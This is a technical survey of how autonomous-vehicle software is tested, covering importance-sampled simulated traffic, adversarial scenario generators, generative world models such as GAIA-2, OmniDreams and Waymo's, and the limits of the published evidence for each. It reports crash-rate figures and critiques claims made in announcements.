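On the 400-metre highway, the tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs in the trained traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the rates for each type of crash. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the trained traffic, but the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold, to 91,000. Equal weights would have reduced it to about 9,400, so the uneven weights made the required number of tests about ten times as large.

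Feng and colleagues also tested a second driving model in the same traffic without retraining it, and again needed about a thousand times fewer tests. This helps developers who release software every few weeks, because they can run a new measurement for each version. But if a new version has a weakness in situations that the criticality measure rates as harmless, the surrounding vehicles will behave normally then, and the weakness will show up no more often than in ordinary traffic.

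Some dangers are also missing from the model of ordinary traffic. For example, the experiments varied the other vehicles and the road layout but not the weather, and the simulated vehicles never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared, well short of an emergency stop. Weighting cannot correct for these gaps, because the missing events have zero probability under P.

### Track tests with real and virtual cars

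For the track tests, the team fitted a Lincoln MKZ hybrid with Autoware, an open-source ADS. The car drove on a 4-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site in Ann Arbor. A traffic simulator tracked the car's position and moved virtual vehicles around it. The test system added these vehicles to Autoware's input, so the software responded as if they were on the track. The tests used the car's real steering, brakes and tyres, but crashes with virtual vehicles caused no damage.

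The often-quoted speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times combines simulation tests, which gave the ratios near 1,000, with track tests, which gave the largest ones. The track figures of more than 20 million tests in ordinary traffic must be calculated, since nobody could have driven that many. None of the ratios include the computing needed to train the background vehicles. The university's announcement, Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing*, gives a thousandfold saving in its headline but a 99.99% cut in test miles, which is ten-thousandfold, in its text.

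It is an open question how far national testing authorities will accept such tests in place of driving on real roads, according to *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*, a Tsinghua University article on Feng's work.

### Checking the ordinary traffic

Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same average result as their simulated ordinary traffic. Its results apply to real roads only if that traffic is realistic, including its rare crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a 2023 paper, tested this for one busy roundabout. The simulated drivers crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout, and the mix of crash types and severities also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020.

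*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a simulated copy of Mcity. The crash rate was 2.93 per million miles in the simulation and 3.00 in Michigan crash records.

This match with crash records is weaker evidence than it seems, because designers can adjust the probability of dangerous behaviour until the simulated total fits. A match with records they had not used for the adjustment would be stronger evidence. The comparisons also involve only human drivers, so they cannot show whether simulated drivers respond realistically to a driverless car, which may stop where a human driver would not.

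### TeraSim and Autoware's crash rate

The Mcity study used TeraSim, an open-source simulator that Sun, Yan and colleagues designed to find failures nobody had listed in advance (*TeraSim*, 2025). It starts with ordinary traffic and adds "adversities", dangerous events that each have a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a vehicle that is at least 5 metres per second slower has a small probability of failing to brake and hitting it. Other adversities include jaywalking pedestrians, swerving cyclists and construction zones that close a lane. The surrounding traffic reacts to each event, so a closed lane can cause a queue that no engineer scripted. Dense reinforcement learning then makes adversities more frequent in the situations where they are most likely to lead to a crash.

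Because the traffic runs continuously, one unlikely event can follow another. In one of Sun and colleagues' tests, a driver cut in front of a car controlled by Autoware, which braked hard and stopped. The road ahead cleared, but Autoware accelerated so hesitantly that the driver behind ran into the car. Sun and colleagues do not treat Autoware as the main cause, but argue that a quicker recovery could have reduced the risk. If the test had ended once the car had avoided the first vehicle, the result would have counted as a success.

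Sun and colleagues also estimated a crash rate from about 6,000 simulated trips, which took 936 hours to run. Autoware crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 240 miles, though they give no margin of error for this rate. They put the human rate at 1.86 crashes per million miles, so Autoware's was about 2,000 times as high. They tested only Autoware's planning module, giving it the exact position of every object and the state of every traffic light. No crash could therefore result from an undetected pedestrian or a misread light, and a car that relied on its own sensors would presumably crash more often.

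The 2026 study reported 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles for Autoware, about 1,000 times the human rate. That ratio is about half the one reported a year earlier, mostly because the human benchmark, which Liu and colleagues took from different crash data, was 61% higher. Autoware's estimated crash rate was only 28% lower.

Neither figure is strong evidence about commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues concede that Autoware may not perform as well as systems such as Waymo's. They chose it because it is available to researchers. Their tests did find fixable faults, including one that made the car stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Autoware's developers corrected that fault after the team reported it.

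### Generators that search only for failures

Other methods look for crashes without estimating how often they would happen. The best-known, adaptive stress testing, uses a reinforcement learning program to add small disturbances to a simulation, such as changes in how another vehicle moves. The program gains reward when the tested car fails and loses reward for unlikely disturbances, so it learns to look for the most likely failures. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* describes a version that finds likely failures from less data.

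The most likely failure alone does not determine the crash rate. Suppose adaptive stress testing finds a sequence of disturbances that causes a crash and has a probability of one in a billion. If no other sequence causes a crash, the crash rate is one in a billion runs. If a million other sequences with similar probabilities also cause crashes, the rate is about one in a thousand. The search could return the same sequence in both cases. To obtain the rate, an analyst has to add up the probabilities of all the sequences that cause a crash, and importance sampling estimates that sum.

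Newer generators differ mainly in how they search:

- Gradient-based methods, such as KING (2022), use a simple mathematical model of how vehicles move. They calculate how a small change in another vehicle's path would affect its distance from the tested car, then shift the path step by step towards a collision.
- Diffusion methods, such as DiffScene (2023), train a network to turn random noise into realistic paths and steer the result towards danger. Because they learn from recorded traffic, they can produce many different paths that look like real driving.
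- Methods guided by language models, such as LLM-Attacker (2025), use the model's general knowledge of traffic to choose which road user should cause trouble. Another program then works out the path.

None of these techniques yields a crash rate by itself. A path steered towards danger by a diffusion model, or proposed by a language model, has no known probability in ordinary traffic. To weight such a path, an analyst would need both that probability and the probability that the generator produces it. A language model's description of a scene as "plausible" does not provide either probability.

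Failure searches are still better for debugging, because an engineer repairing a planner needs clear examples but doesn't need weights. A sampler used to estimate a rate has to cover every important danger roughly in proportion to its likelihood, so it may generate many versions of a fault the engineer already understands.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a planner for a commercial truck. It then condenses the large set of failures with principal component analysis, which looks for the few patterns that explain most of the variation in the data. The sideways disturbances that caused failures followed a consistent pattern, while the forward and backward ones varied more. Disturbances rebuilt from these patterns reproduced failures in every scenario tested, so an engineer could study a few patterns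 instead of replaying every failure.

### Implausible and unavoidable scenes

A generator rewarded for every crash may produce crashes that are unrealistic or unavoidable. It can swerve a vehicle into the tested car in a way that no real driver would, or make a vehicle cut in so close that no car could stop. Critics object that testers learn little about the planner from such crashes, and that a planner trained on many of them might learn the wrong behavior. The two defects need different remedies because either can occur without the other.

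Importance sampling largely keeps implausible scenes from distorting the estimate, as long as the model of ordinary traffic is accurate. A manoeuvre that almost never happens on real roads gets a tiny weight, so it barely affects the result. A pure failure search has no such correction, though adaptive stress testing partly compensates by penalising unlikely disturbances.

A crash-rate estimate should include unavoidable crashes, because the human benchmark also includes them. Engineers looking for faults, however, can filter them out to avoid investigating crashes that the vehicle's brakes could not have prevented. In 300 runs on the truck planner with DiFS, a diffusion-based failure search, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* counts nine collisions and ten near misses. It classifies four of the collisions as unavoidable, because the truck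 would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared to avoid them, and the other five as planner failures.

The required braking is v²/(2d), where v is the speed at which the truck is closing on the obstacle and d is the gap between them. At 15 metres per second and a gap of 15 metres, the truck must brake at 7.5 m/s², so the filter does not count the collision against the planner. If the truck had already slowed to 12 metres per second at the same gap, it would have needed only 4.8 m/s² and could have stopped. The result therefore depends on when the analyst applies the formula. When a child appears from behind a row of parked cars, the planner may be unable to avoid a collision because it made the mistake of approaching too fast. A filter that considers only braking also ignores the possibility of steering around the obstacle.

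Liu and colleagues apply a similar filter before the test, using human behaviour as the limit. Besides measuring the crash rate, they give Autoware something like a driving test with 14 tasks, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. For that task, they extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and used the drivers' braking to grade each possible test case. They exclude cases as infeasible if they require harder braking than any driver in the data achieved. They run each remaining case three times and count it as failed if any run ends in a collision.

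Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tasks. It collided with the pedestrian in 79% of cases where the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in none where the pedestrian used one. Unfair tests are unlikely to explain that difference, because the infeasible cases had been excluded. But the human limit may be too lenient. A computer can start braking sooner than a person, so the excluded cases could include some in which a good ADS would prevent a death.

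Other researchers build the filter into the generator. *FREA* (2024) uses feasibility to guide the generator towards dangerous scenes that the tested car can still escape. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares training on replayed traffic, ordinary attacks and "solvable" attacks. The policy crashed in 18.7% of test runs after training on replayed traffic, 16.0% after ordinary attacks and 14.8% after solvable ones. The difference between the two kinds of attack is smaller than the variation between repeated training runs, so the case for solvable attacks depends more on training speed. With them, the policy needed 27% fewer training steps to bring its crash rate below 16%.

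Selecting solvable scenes by how much the policy could still learn from them made a bigger difference, lowering the crash rate to 11.8%. A policy learns little from easy scenes or hopeless ones. The useful scenes lie in between, and they change as the policy improves.

### Training on crashes and near misses

Near misses lie in that middle range. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) justifies using them with Fisher information, which measures how much data reveals about an unknown quantity. Adding events whose estimated crash probability exceeds some threshold increases this information without requiring more crashes. The benefit depends on how accurate the model's estimates are, which is hard to check because few crashes have been recorded in such situations.

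Developers can also generate near misses deliberately. In *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) designed rewards that lead background vehicles to produce near misses, and trained these vehicles together with the tested car. As the car improved, the background vehicles had to create harder situations to bring it close to a crash. Yang and colleagues report that both the car and the background vehicles became more capable during training.

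In July 2026 the University of Michigan announced a larger result, from a study published in *Nature Communications* earlier that year. According to Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, training with simulated near misses as well as crashes improved "safety performance" by 90% in tests at Mcity. UMTRI's *Self-driving cars*, from the university's transportation research institute, explains that the method generates valuable situations in simulation and prioritizes them in training. Henry Liu, the director of Mcity, says that near misses occur a thousand times as often as crashes in simulated testing, so they greatly increase the number of useful examples.

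Neither announcement defines the 90%. It could mean a 90% lower crash rate, 90% fewer failed test cases or a better score on some combined measure. One picture caption gives the figure as "up to 90%", which suggests some results were smaller. The announcements also omit what the new training was compared with. A planner that had never trained on dangerous events would be much easier to improve than one already trained on crashes. Even if the figure means a tenfold drop in crashes, software as weak as Autoware would still crash about 100 times as often as human drivers. The announcements therefore support the claim that near misses help in training, but not any claim about how safe the resulting car would be.

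Liu also describes what he calls the seesaw problem, in which engineers train the network on variations of a fault, and later another side of the same fault appears, or an entirely new one. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes three copies of the same driving policy that were trained on different mixes of scenes and then given the same test. The copy trained in the densest traffic, with the smallest safety margins, accepted a narrow gap and hit another vehicle. The copy trained in the lightest traffic avoided the conflict but swerved off the road. The third slowed down early and got through. These results show why developers cannot judge a retrained planner only on the kind of scene they trained it to handle. A test that counted only collisions with other vehicles would have passed the copy that swerved off the road. The training mixes differed in several ways at once, so the comparison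 does not show which feature of the training made the difference.

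## How world models generate driving events

The TeraSim tests covered only Autoware's planning module. To test the perception software too, a simulator has to produce the images and lidar readings that the car would record as it moves. Some world models can do this. They learn from recorded driving, and often from general video, to generate the next moment of sensor data from the moments before it.

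### Compressing a scene and predicting the next one

Raw video is too bulky to predict pixel by pixel, so most of these models compress it first. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model from the British company Wayve does this. About one second of video from one camera, or 24 frames of 448 by 960 pixels, contains 31 million numbers, which an encoder network reduces to about 81,000. This compressed version, called a latent code, is a grid of 14 by 30 cells for every eight frames, with 64 numbers in each cell.

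Wayve trained the encoder together with a decoder that rebuilds the video from the code, so the code mostly retains what makes the picture look right and can lose details that matter for safety. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a distant pedestrian only a few pixels tall shares a cell with the background. Later stages cannot restore the pedestrian if the encoder drops them.

The world model itself predicts codes. In its simplest form, it learns the conditional distribution

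pθ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ, c)

- xₜ is the code for the scene at moment t, and xₜ₊₁ is the code for the next moment.
- aₜ is the car's own action at moment t, which GAIA-2 expresses as a speed and a curvature of the path.
- c stands for any other conditions the engineer sets, such as the weather, the number of lanes or the positions of other road users.
- θ stands for the network's parameters, of which GAIA-2 has 8.4 billion.

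The distribution assigns a probability to each possible next scene, given the scenes so far, the car's actions and the conditions. GAIA-2 predicts codes for several future moments at once, so its inputs also include the car's actions at the later moments.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that ranges from robotics to finance, gives the general case as pθ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ). The underlying state of the world is s, what the sensors observe is o, and the action is a. The reward, r, matters when the model helps to choose actions. A child hidden behind a parked van is part of s but not o, so the model has to infer the child's presence from past observations, if it can at all.

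Developers want a distribution of possible outcomes rather than a single forecast. If the car ahead at a junction may turn left or go straight, a network that outputs one best guess will tend to average the two into a blur. A network that draws samples can produce a clear image of the car turning left on one run and going straight on the next.

*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) drew such samples by next-token prediction, the method language models use to write text. It turned video, text and actions into discrete tokens, which are entries from a fixed list, and trained a network to predict the next token in the sequence.

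GAIA-2 uses flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods behind most image generators. In training, the developer takes a real future code x and some random noise ε, and mixes them:

z = τx + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives the mixture z and the mixing level τ, which lies between 0 and 1, and learns to output the difference x − ε. Suppose one number in the code should be 0.8 and the noise is −0.4. At τ = 0.25, the network receives −0.1, and the correct output is 1.2. Adding the remaining three quarters of that difference gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2, or 0.8.

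When the model generates a new scene, many futures are possible and there is no recorded answer to aim for, so the network outputs an average direction. GAIA-2 therefore starts from pure noise and takes 50 small steps, recalculating the direction at each one. Different starting noise leads to a different future. Zeng and Dong cite the driving model Orbis, in which flow matching stayed stable over longer sequences than discrete tokens did.

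Finally, the decoder expands the predicted codes into video. GAIA-2's decoder expands several codes together, which keeps the video consistent from frame to frame.

### Putting the tested software in the loop

In closed-loop simulation, the actions come from the software under test. Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, describe such a loop for a world model from the chip company NVIDIA:

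1. The driving policy, a network that does the planner's job directly from camera images, receives the latest frames and outputs a path.
2. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator, moves the car along that path and updates the other road users. The system then draws the result as a bare map, with lines for lanes and a box for each vehicle or pedestrian.
3. OmniDreams combines this map with a text prompt about weather and lighting and with its memory of recent frames, and generates the next frames.
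4. AlpaSim passes those frames to the policy, and the cycle repeats.

OmniDreams renders the scene, while separate traffic and physics services largely determine what happens in it. The map that reaches the model already contains every road user's position, so more realistic video does not make up for unrealistic simulated drivers.

OmniDreams generates frames in batches. With four cameras, each batch covers 16 frames, or 533 milliseconds at 30 frames per second. The paths of the car and everyone around it are fixed until the batch ends. At 15 metres per second, the car travels 8 metres in that time, so a policy that replans every tenth of a second on the road may hit a simulated pedestrian it would have avoided in reality. Basant and colleagues hope to reduce the batch to one frame.

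Errors also build up, because each batch depends on earlier generated frames. A model trained only on real past frames has not been trained to continue from its own slightly flawed ones. Basant and colleagues therefore train OmniDreams partly on its own output, with a second, longer-memory model as its teacher. They measure the result by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the statistics of generated and real video and is lower when the two are more alike. With this teacher, FVD rises from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. With the other teacher, it rises from 109.3 to 409.2. The longer-memory teacher clearly helps, but the video still drifts a long way from real footage in 20 seconds, which is a reason for caution about the claim that quality stays decent for minutes.

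Making the model faster also reduced video quality. The single-camera version generates eight frames in 118 milliseconds on one GB300, a recent NVIDIA processor, which is faster than real time. Generating four camera views in real time takes several processors, and the fastest set-up uses 16. To reach these speeds, the team replaced the decoder with a lighter one, which raised the FVD of short clips from 24.8 to 45.4. A standard vehicle detector's score on the same clips fell less, from 0.400 to 0.376. NVIDIA writes on its research page that making the model real-time did not reduce quality, but the figures it gives there are for the slower decoder.

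### Three uses of a world model

Developers use world models to make training data, test driving software and help a planner choose its next action. The same model error causes different problems in each use.

Developers can create training data by altering recorded drives. Russell and colleagues add some noise to the codes of a real clip, then remove it under new conditions, so that a sunny drive takes place in rain, at night or in snow. They can also regenerate a scene as a different vehicle's cameras would record it, which helps a company put its software into a new van.

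The altered clip keeps the car's original path. This is ideal for perception software, which must find the same cyclist in worse light, but it can be harmful for a planner. A person who drove a street at 50 kilometres per hour in sunshine would have driven more slowly in snow, so the altered clip shows a car driving at dry-road speed on snow. Developers who train planners this way should correct the speeds or leave such clips out.

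A world model used as a closed-loop simulator must respond to whatever the tested car does, including actions no human driver took in the recordings. Developers can also train a planner inside the model. Zeng and Dong describe Think2Drive, which runs many imagined drives in parallel in the compressed space because this takes far less computation than generating full video. In a simulator, a wrong prediction can cause a bad planner to pass or a good one to fail, but engineers can still inspect the run afterwards.

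A world model can also run in the car, where it helps the planner choose between actions. For example, when the car comes up behind a double-parked lorry, the planner can propose waiting, pulling out now, or pulling out after the oncoming car has passed. The world model predicts the next few seconds for each option, a scoring function weighs progress against the risk of a collision, and the planner carries out the option with the best score. It then repeats the comparison with new sensor data.

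This use does not require the world model to generate images. MuZero, a game-playing system that Zidan and colleagues describe, predicts only the quantities that matter for choosing a move. LCDrive, a driving system, alternates between proposing actions and predicting latent codes before it commits to a path. FutureX, another driving system, runs its world model only when the scene is complicated enough to justify the delay.

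When a planner compares predicted futures and picks the option with the best outcome, it tends to pick options whose outcomes the world model has overestimated. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that oncoming drivers will slow down, the planner will rate pulling out now too highly. Experiments have found biases of this kind.

### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Before generative models became good enough, developers could already simulate camera images with neural reconstruction, which builds a 3D copy of one recorded drive. In Gaussian splatting, now a common technique, the copy consists of a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs' position, shape, colour and transparency until they reproduce the recorded images from each camera position. The simulator can then show the scene from a slightly different position, or with another car's movements changed.

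The copy is accurate near the recorded path, because cameras half a metre to the left would see mostly the same surfaces. If the tested car turns into a side street that the recording car drove past, its cameras see surfaces that the recording doesn't cover, and the image breaks up into blur, ghost images and floating fragments. Pedestrians are hard to reproduce even near the path, because their bodies change shape as they walk.

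Basant and colleagues measured this degradation. They ran driving policies in AlpaSim, saved the resulting paths, and replayed each one in both OmniDreams and NuRec, NVIDIA's reconstruction software. Near the recorded path, the two produced video of comparable realism. Farther from it, NuRec's FVD rose sharply, while OmniDreams's stayed much more stable.

A good FVD means that the generated video resembles real driving in general, but the building it shows behind a parked van may not be the one that stands there. Any plausible building will usually do for testing a planner. But an investigator who wants to know whether a car could have seen a child one second earlier needs the real gap between the parked cars, because an invented gap can't be used to answer that question.

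The methods can be combined. Basant and colleagues retrained OmniDreams on pairs of damaged reconstructions and clean images, and it repaired the damaged frames while keeping the layout. This seems a sensible compromise because the recording still determines most of the scene. But where the recording has a gap, the model still invents the missing content. Reconstruction also needs far less computing than generation once the scene has been built.

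### What the developers have shown and measured

| System | Training | Output | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo World Model (2026) | Genie 3, adapted to driving | Camera and lidar | Example videos |
| GAIA-2 (2025) | About 25 million two-second clips from three countries | Up to five cameras | Example videos; scores for image quality and control |
| GAIA-3 (2025) | Ten times as much data as GAIA-2 | Video | Company statements about agreement with road results |
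| OmniDreams (2026) | Cosmos, plus about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries | Four cameras in real time | Example videos; image scores; a comparison with reconstruction |

Waymo announced its World Model in February 2026. It is an adaptation of Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive 3D environments. Engineers can control it in three ways:

- Driving actions change what the Waymo car does. An engineer can replay a recorded drive in which the car yielded and find out whether it could safely have gone first.
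- Scene layout sets the road, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Language changes the time of day or the weather, or produces a whole scene from a description.

The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. This could be the most useful feature for rare events, because other people film many more of them than Waymo's cars encounter. In one published example, the simulation starts from a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle and switches to generated camera and lidar data as the Waymo car takes evasive action.

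These are all demonstrations, and The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* notes that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Waymo says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, but not how many of those miles use the new model.

Wayve has published more about how its models work. Russell and colleagues scored 1,024 GAIA-2 samples of general driving on image realism, consistency of motion, and how closely generated road users filled the boxes that engineers had specified for them. Dangerous scenes, such as a car braking suddenly or another speeding through a junction, appear only as examples, so readers can't tell how often GAIA-2 gets them right.

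The company addressed this more directly with GAIA-3 in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that in early studies, GAIA-3's simulated tests closely matched real driving results and the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. A developer needs to establish this close agreement, but the article gives no figures for it. It also does not define rejection, which presumably means discarding tests whose video is unusable. Wayve is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to find out whether models such as GAIA-3 are valid for safety evaluation, so that question was evidently still open.

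OmniDreams grew out of Cosmos, NVIDIA's family of general video-generating models. Basant and colleagues ran four driving policies through 501 scenes, once with images from NuRec and once with images from OmniDreams. Both simulators ranked the policies in the same order by total incidents, which the team calls direct evidence that OmniDreams is a faithful proxy for the real world.

That conclusion goes too far. The reference was a reconstruction, not real driving, and both runs used the same simulated traffic and physics, so a fault in either would have affected both results. Three of the four policies were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four cameras, two cameras or one, and most people would have guessed their order in advance. The team also counted an incident only when the car was within 4 metres of its recorded path. That rule keeps the reconstructions reliable, but it excludes the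 drives for which a generative simulator is most needed. The test does show that changing the source of images did not change the policies' ranking under these conditions.

The fourth policy was OmniDreams itself, retrained to output a path. In a separate test on 574 reconstructed scenes, it collided in 4.2% of runs, compared with 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5. Most of the gap came from rear collisions. Front collision rates were nearly the same, at 0.9% and 1.0%.

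Tesla has a similar simulator. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, presented it as a network that generates future camera video from the current state and the car's next action. His presentation was also a demonstration. Tesla can connect the simulator to its driving software to evaluate new versions in closed loop.

Stanford University's HAI research institute concludes in an issue brief that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use. A regulator who receives simulation results from two companies has no common test for judging the quality of either simulator.

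### From a prompt to a test result: a flooded street

One of Waymo's example videos shows furniture floating in a flooded suburban cul-de-sac. Waymo has recalled cars that drove into standing water, so its engineers have good reason to want such a scene. Waymo's announcement doesn't include how the driving software performed there, but the published designs show what a test would involve.

The engineer starts with a recorded street and a prompt that asks for a flood. The prompt controls how the water looks, but five centimetres of brown water can look much like fifty. The engineer can add clues to the depth, such as parked cars with water up to their door handles, but someone has to decide what the depth is, because a useful taxi must drive through shallow puddles and stay out of deep water.

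The model then generates the sensor data. Calm water reflects a shallow-angle laser beam away from the sensor, so a real lidar receives few returns from the surface, or false ones from objects mirrored in it. If the generated lidar data shows a flat, solid surface instead, the perception software is given a different problem from the one a real puddle presents. Engineers can check for this error by comparing the output with recordings of real puddles.

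Next, the driving software reacts. If it slows the car, the model generates a slower approach, and the water fills more of the image as the car gets closer. The test ends when the car stops or its wheels enter the flood.

In a system like OmniDreams, the flood exists only in the images, because the simulator's map contains lanes and boxes but no water. To detect whether the wheels entered the water, the engineer has to draw the flooded area on the map or have a person watch the video. If the car drives in, the physics service will treat the road as dry unless someone has modelled drag, buoyancy and a failing motor. The test can show whether the car stops, but it cannot usefully predict what happens to a passenger if the car keeps going.

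Suppose the engineer generates 200 variations and the car enters the water in 14 of them, a failure rate of 7% among these generated floods. The engineer can use this rate to compare two software versions if both are tested on the same 200 scenes and also on the streets without deep water, to count needless stops. To turn the result into a rate per mile, the engineer would have to weight the scenes by how often real floods like them occur.

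### What general video can supply

Waymo argues that a simulator trained only on a company's own road data is limited to that company's experience, whereas Genie 3 has learned from an enormous range of video. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. NVIDIA makes the same argument for Cosmos, using storms and a mattress on a car roof as examples.

The argument is convincing for appearance. A model trained on many videos of elephants can put one on a city street, and engineers can use the result to test whether the perception software detects a large grey animal at all. The argument is less certain for lidar. General video contains no lidar data, so Waymo had to train the model further to produce it. That training presumably included few elephants or none, so the model has to extrapolate an elephant's lidar image from those of cars, people and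 other things that Waymo's fleet has encountered.

Unusual objects can also cause mismatches between the images and the rest of the simulator. Basant and colleagues found that when they painted an unfamiliar object into the first frame, the video often went wrong because the map contained no box for it. A variant trained with some boxes randomly removed generated plausible motion for such objects. But a simulator that detects collisions by checking boxes still cannot register a crash with an object that has none.

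It is less certain that world models get the physics right than the appearance. Video of cars on snow shows what sliding looks like, but it seldom shows how slippery the road was, how hard the driver braked or what tyres the car had. OmniDreams avoids this problem by leaving the car's motion to AlpaSim, but a prompt for snow then turns the road white without making it slippery. Unless an engineer also changes the grip in the physics service, the simulated braking distances will be those for dry asphalt.

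Other people's reactions matter even more in most dangerous encounters. In one GAIA-2 example, Russell and colleagues steer the car into oncoming traffic, and the oncoming vehicle swerves to avoid it. That reaction is plausible, but some real drivers would brake and others would not react in time. A test result depends on how common each reaction is, which one video cannot establish. Ordinary driving recordings contain few examples from which to learn these frequencies, and the clips people post online are not a representative sample.

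Russell and colleagues gave GAIA-2 only a speed profile in which a stationary car starts to move, and it generated a British traffic light changing to green. The model had correctly learned that cars usually set off because the light has changed. But if a defective planner sets off at a red light in a safety test, a model that treats the action as evidence about the scene may turn the light green, which would hide the fault. Statisticians distinguish between observing an action and intervening to cause it, and recorded driving mostly provides observations. Engineers can reduce the risk by specifying the signal in the scene layout, as Waymo's controls allow, but they can't specify every driver's reaction without deciding the outcome of the test themselves.

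General video also does not show how often events happen on the road, and developers deliberately distort the frequencies in their driving data. Wayve balances its training clips across combinations of conditions, and NVIDIA gives extra weight to rare weather and construction zones. For unusual scenes, Russell and colleagues also use guidance, in which the network makes one prediction with the engineer's conditions and another without them, and the generator exaggerates the difference. The output follows the request more closely, but it is no longer a fair sample from the distribution the model learned. These choices make sense for producing rare scenes, but they make the model's own frequencies useless as estimates of risk.

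Someone also has to think of a hazard before writing a prompt for it, as someone at Waymo did with the elephant. Language control is therefore best suited to hazards that engineers can name but have not recorded, which are a large and valuable group, and is less useful for hazards that nobody has foreseen. An engineer could run the model without a prompt, but most of the output would then resemble most of its training data, in which surprises are rare.

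## Experiments with world models on dangerous events

A world model trained mostly on uneventful driving can mispredict a danger already in view. A planner that relies on the prediction may then keep driving towards a pedestrian, because the generated future shows the pedestrian unharmed. In 2026 researchers measured how often such errors occur. They also tested whether training on generated scenes improves driving software in general or only on generated scenes.

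### Why recorded drives teach safe endings

Driving recordings contain few dangerous moments, a problem known as the curse of rarity. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November preprint from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is about how those moments end. The people who record driving data brake or steer away before most conflicts turn into crashes, so the risky situations in public datasets such as nuScenes, a collection of ordinary city drives, almost always end safely. A world model trained on this data learns what follows danger only from cases that everyone survived, hence the term "survivorship bias".

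More recordings of the same kind would not remove the bias. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 pedestrians who step towards the road. Drivers brake for 900 of them and carry on past the other 100, who have already stopped. Carrying on is always safe in these data, which contain no case of a driver carrying on in front of a pedestrian who keeps walking. If a planner uses the model to predict what would happen in that case, the model is likely to generate a pedestrian who stops. GAIA-2's traffic light turned green for a similar reason.

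### Predicting a crash half a second ahead

The Wisconsin team tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, on 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of accident recordings. In every video, the car carrying the camera was involved in the crash. The team gave each model a single frame and the path the car went on to take, but no information about how other road users would move. Each model then generated about four seconds of video. The team started the predictions at four moments, from two seconds to half a second before impact, and labelled every generated video by eye as a collision or no collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

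Starting from half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. Most often, the generated car did not follow its instructed path, for example because it stopped. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the car so the gap never closed, or the whole scene froze. These errors account for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for each model. In one scene leading up to a side collision, Vista made the crossing van disappear.

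The team then trained what it calls a neutral world model, starting from a general video generator. The training set combined 7,700 clips from nuScenes with 7,939 from MM-AU, 6,194 of which show crashes. Dashcam videos don't record how the car moved, so the team estimated each path from the images. After the team repeated clips of turns to balance the set, crashes made up 41% of the training samples. The team also gave extra weight to errors in areas of the picture containing road users, which otherwise contribute little to the total error compared with the background.

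The new model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes at the half-second mark. A model trained on so many crashes might also generate them where none occurred, so the team ran it on uneventful clips. It produced false collisions in 8% of 50 clips from MM-AU, compared with 2% for each of the older models. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model's false-collision rate exceeded 1%.

Even a 1% rate of false collisions would be high in continuous use. If one decision in 1,000 involved a real conflict, a model with these rates would produce about twelve false collisions for every correct one. A sample of 100 clips is also too small to establish that the rate is as low as 1%.

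The increase from about 10% to 86% probably overstates what the accident videos contributed. The new model differs from Vista and GEM in its training method as well as its data, and the test crashes come from the same collection as its training crashes. The path may also reveal the crash. The new model receives the path as four positions, and at the half-second start all four lie after the impact, so a model trained on crash videos could recognise a crash partly from how the car's own motion ends. The uneventful clips can't rule this out because their paths contain no impact, but tests with hypothetical paths are better evidence.

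### Choosing between two paths

In those tests, the world model generates one video for each path the car might take. A standard object detector then finds the road users in the generated frames, and a program estimates their distance from the car. Each path receives the reward

R = S × (5T + 5P + 2C) / 12

- S is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre. If that happens after t seconds of the four-second video, S falls to t/8.
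- T is the time until anyone comes within a metre, divided by four seconds, or 1 if nobody does.
- P normally rewards progress. If the model predicts a conflict when the car carries on, P rewards slowing down instead.
- C rewards smooth driving.

If a pedestrian comes within half a metre after two seconds, S is 0.25 and T is at most 0.5, so the path can score no more than about 0.2. The car takes the path with the higher reward, so even with a good formula the method fails if the pedestrian disappears from the model's prediction.

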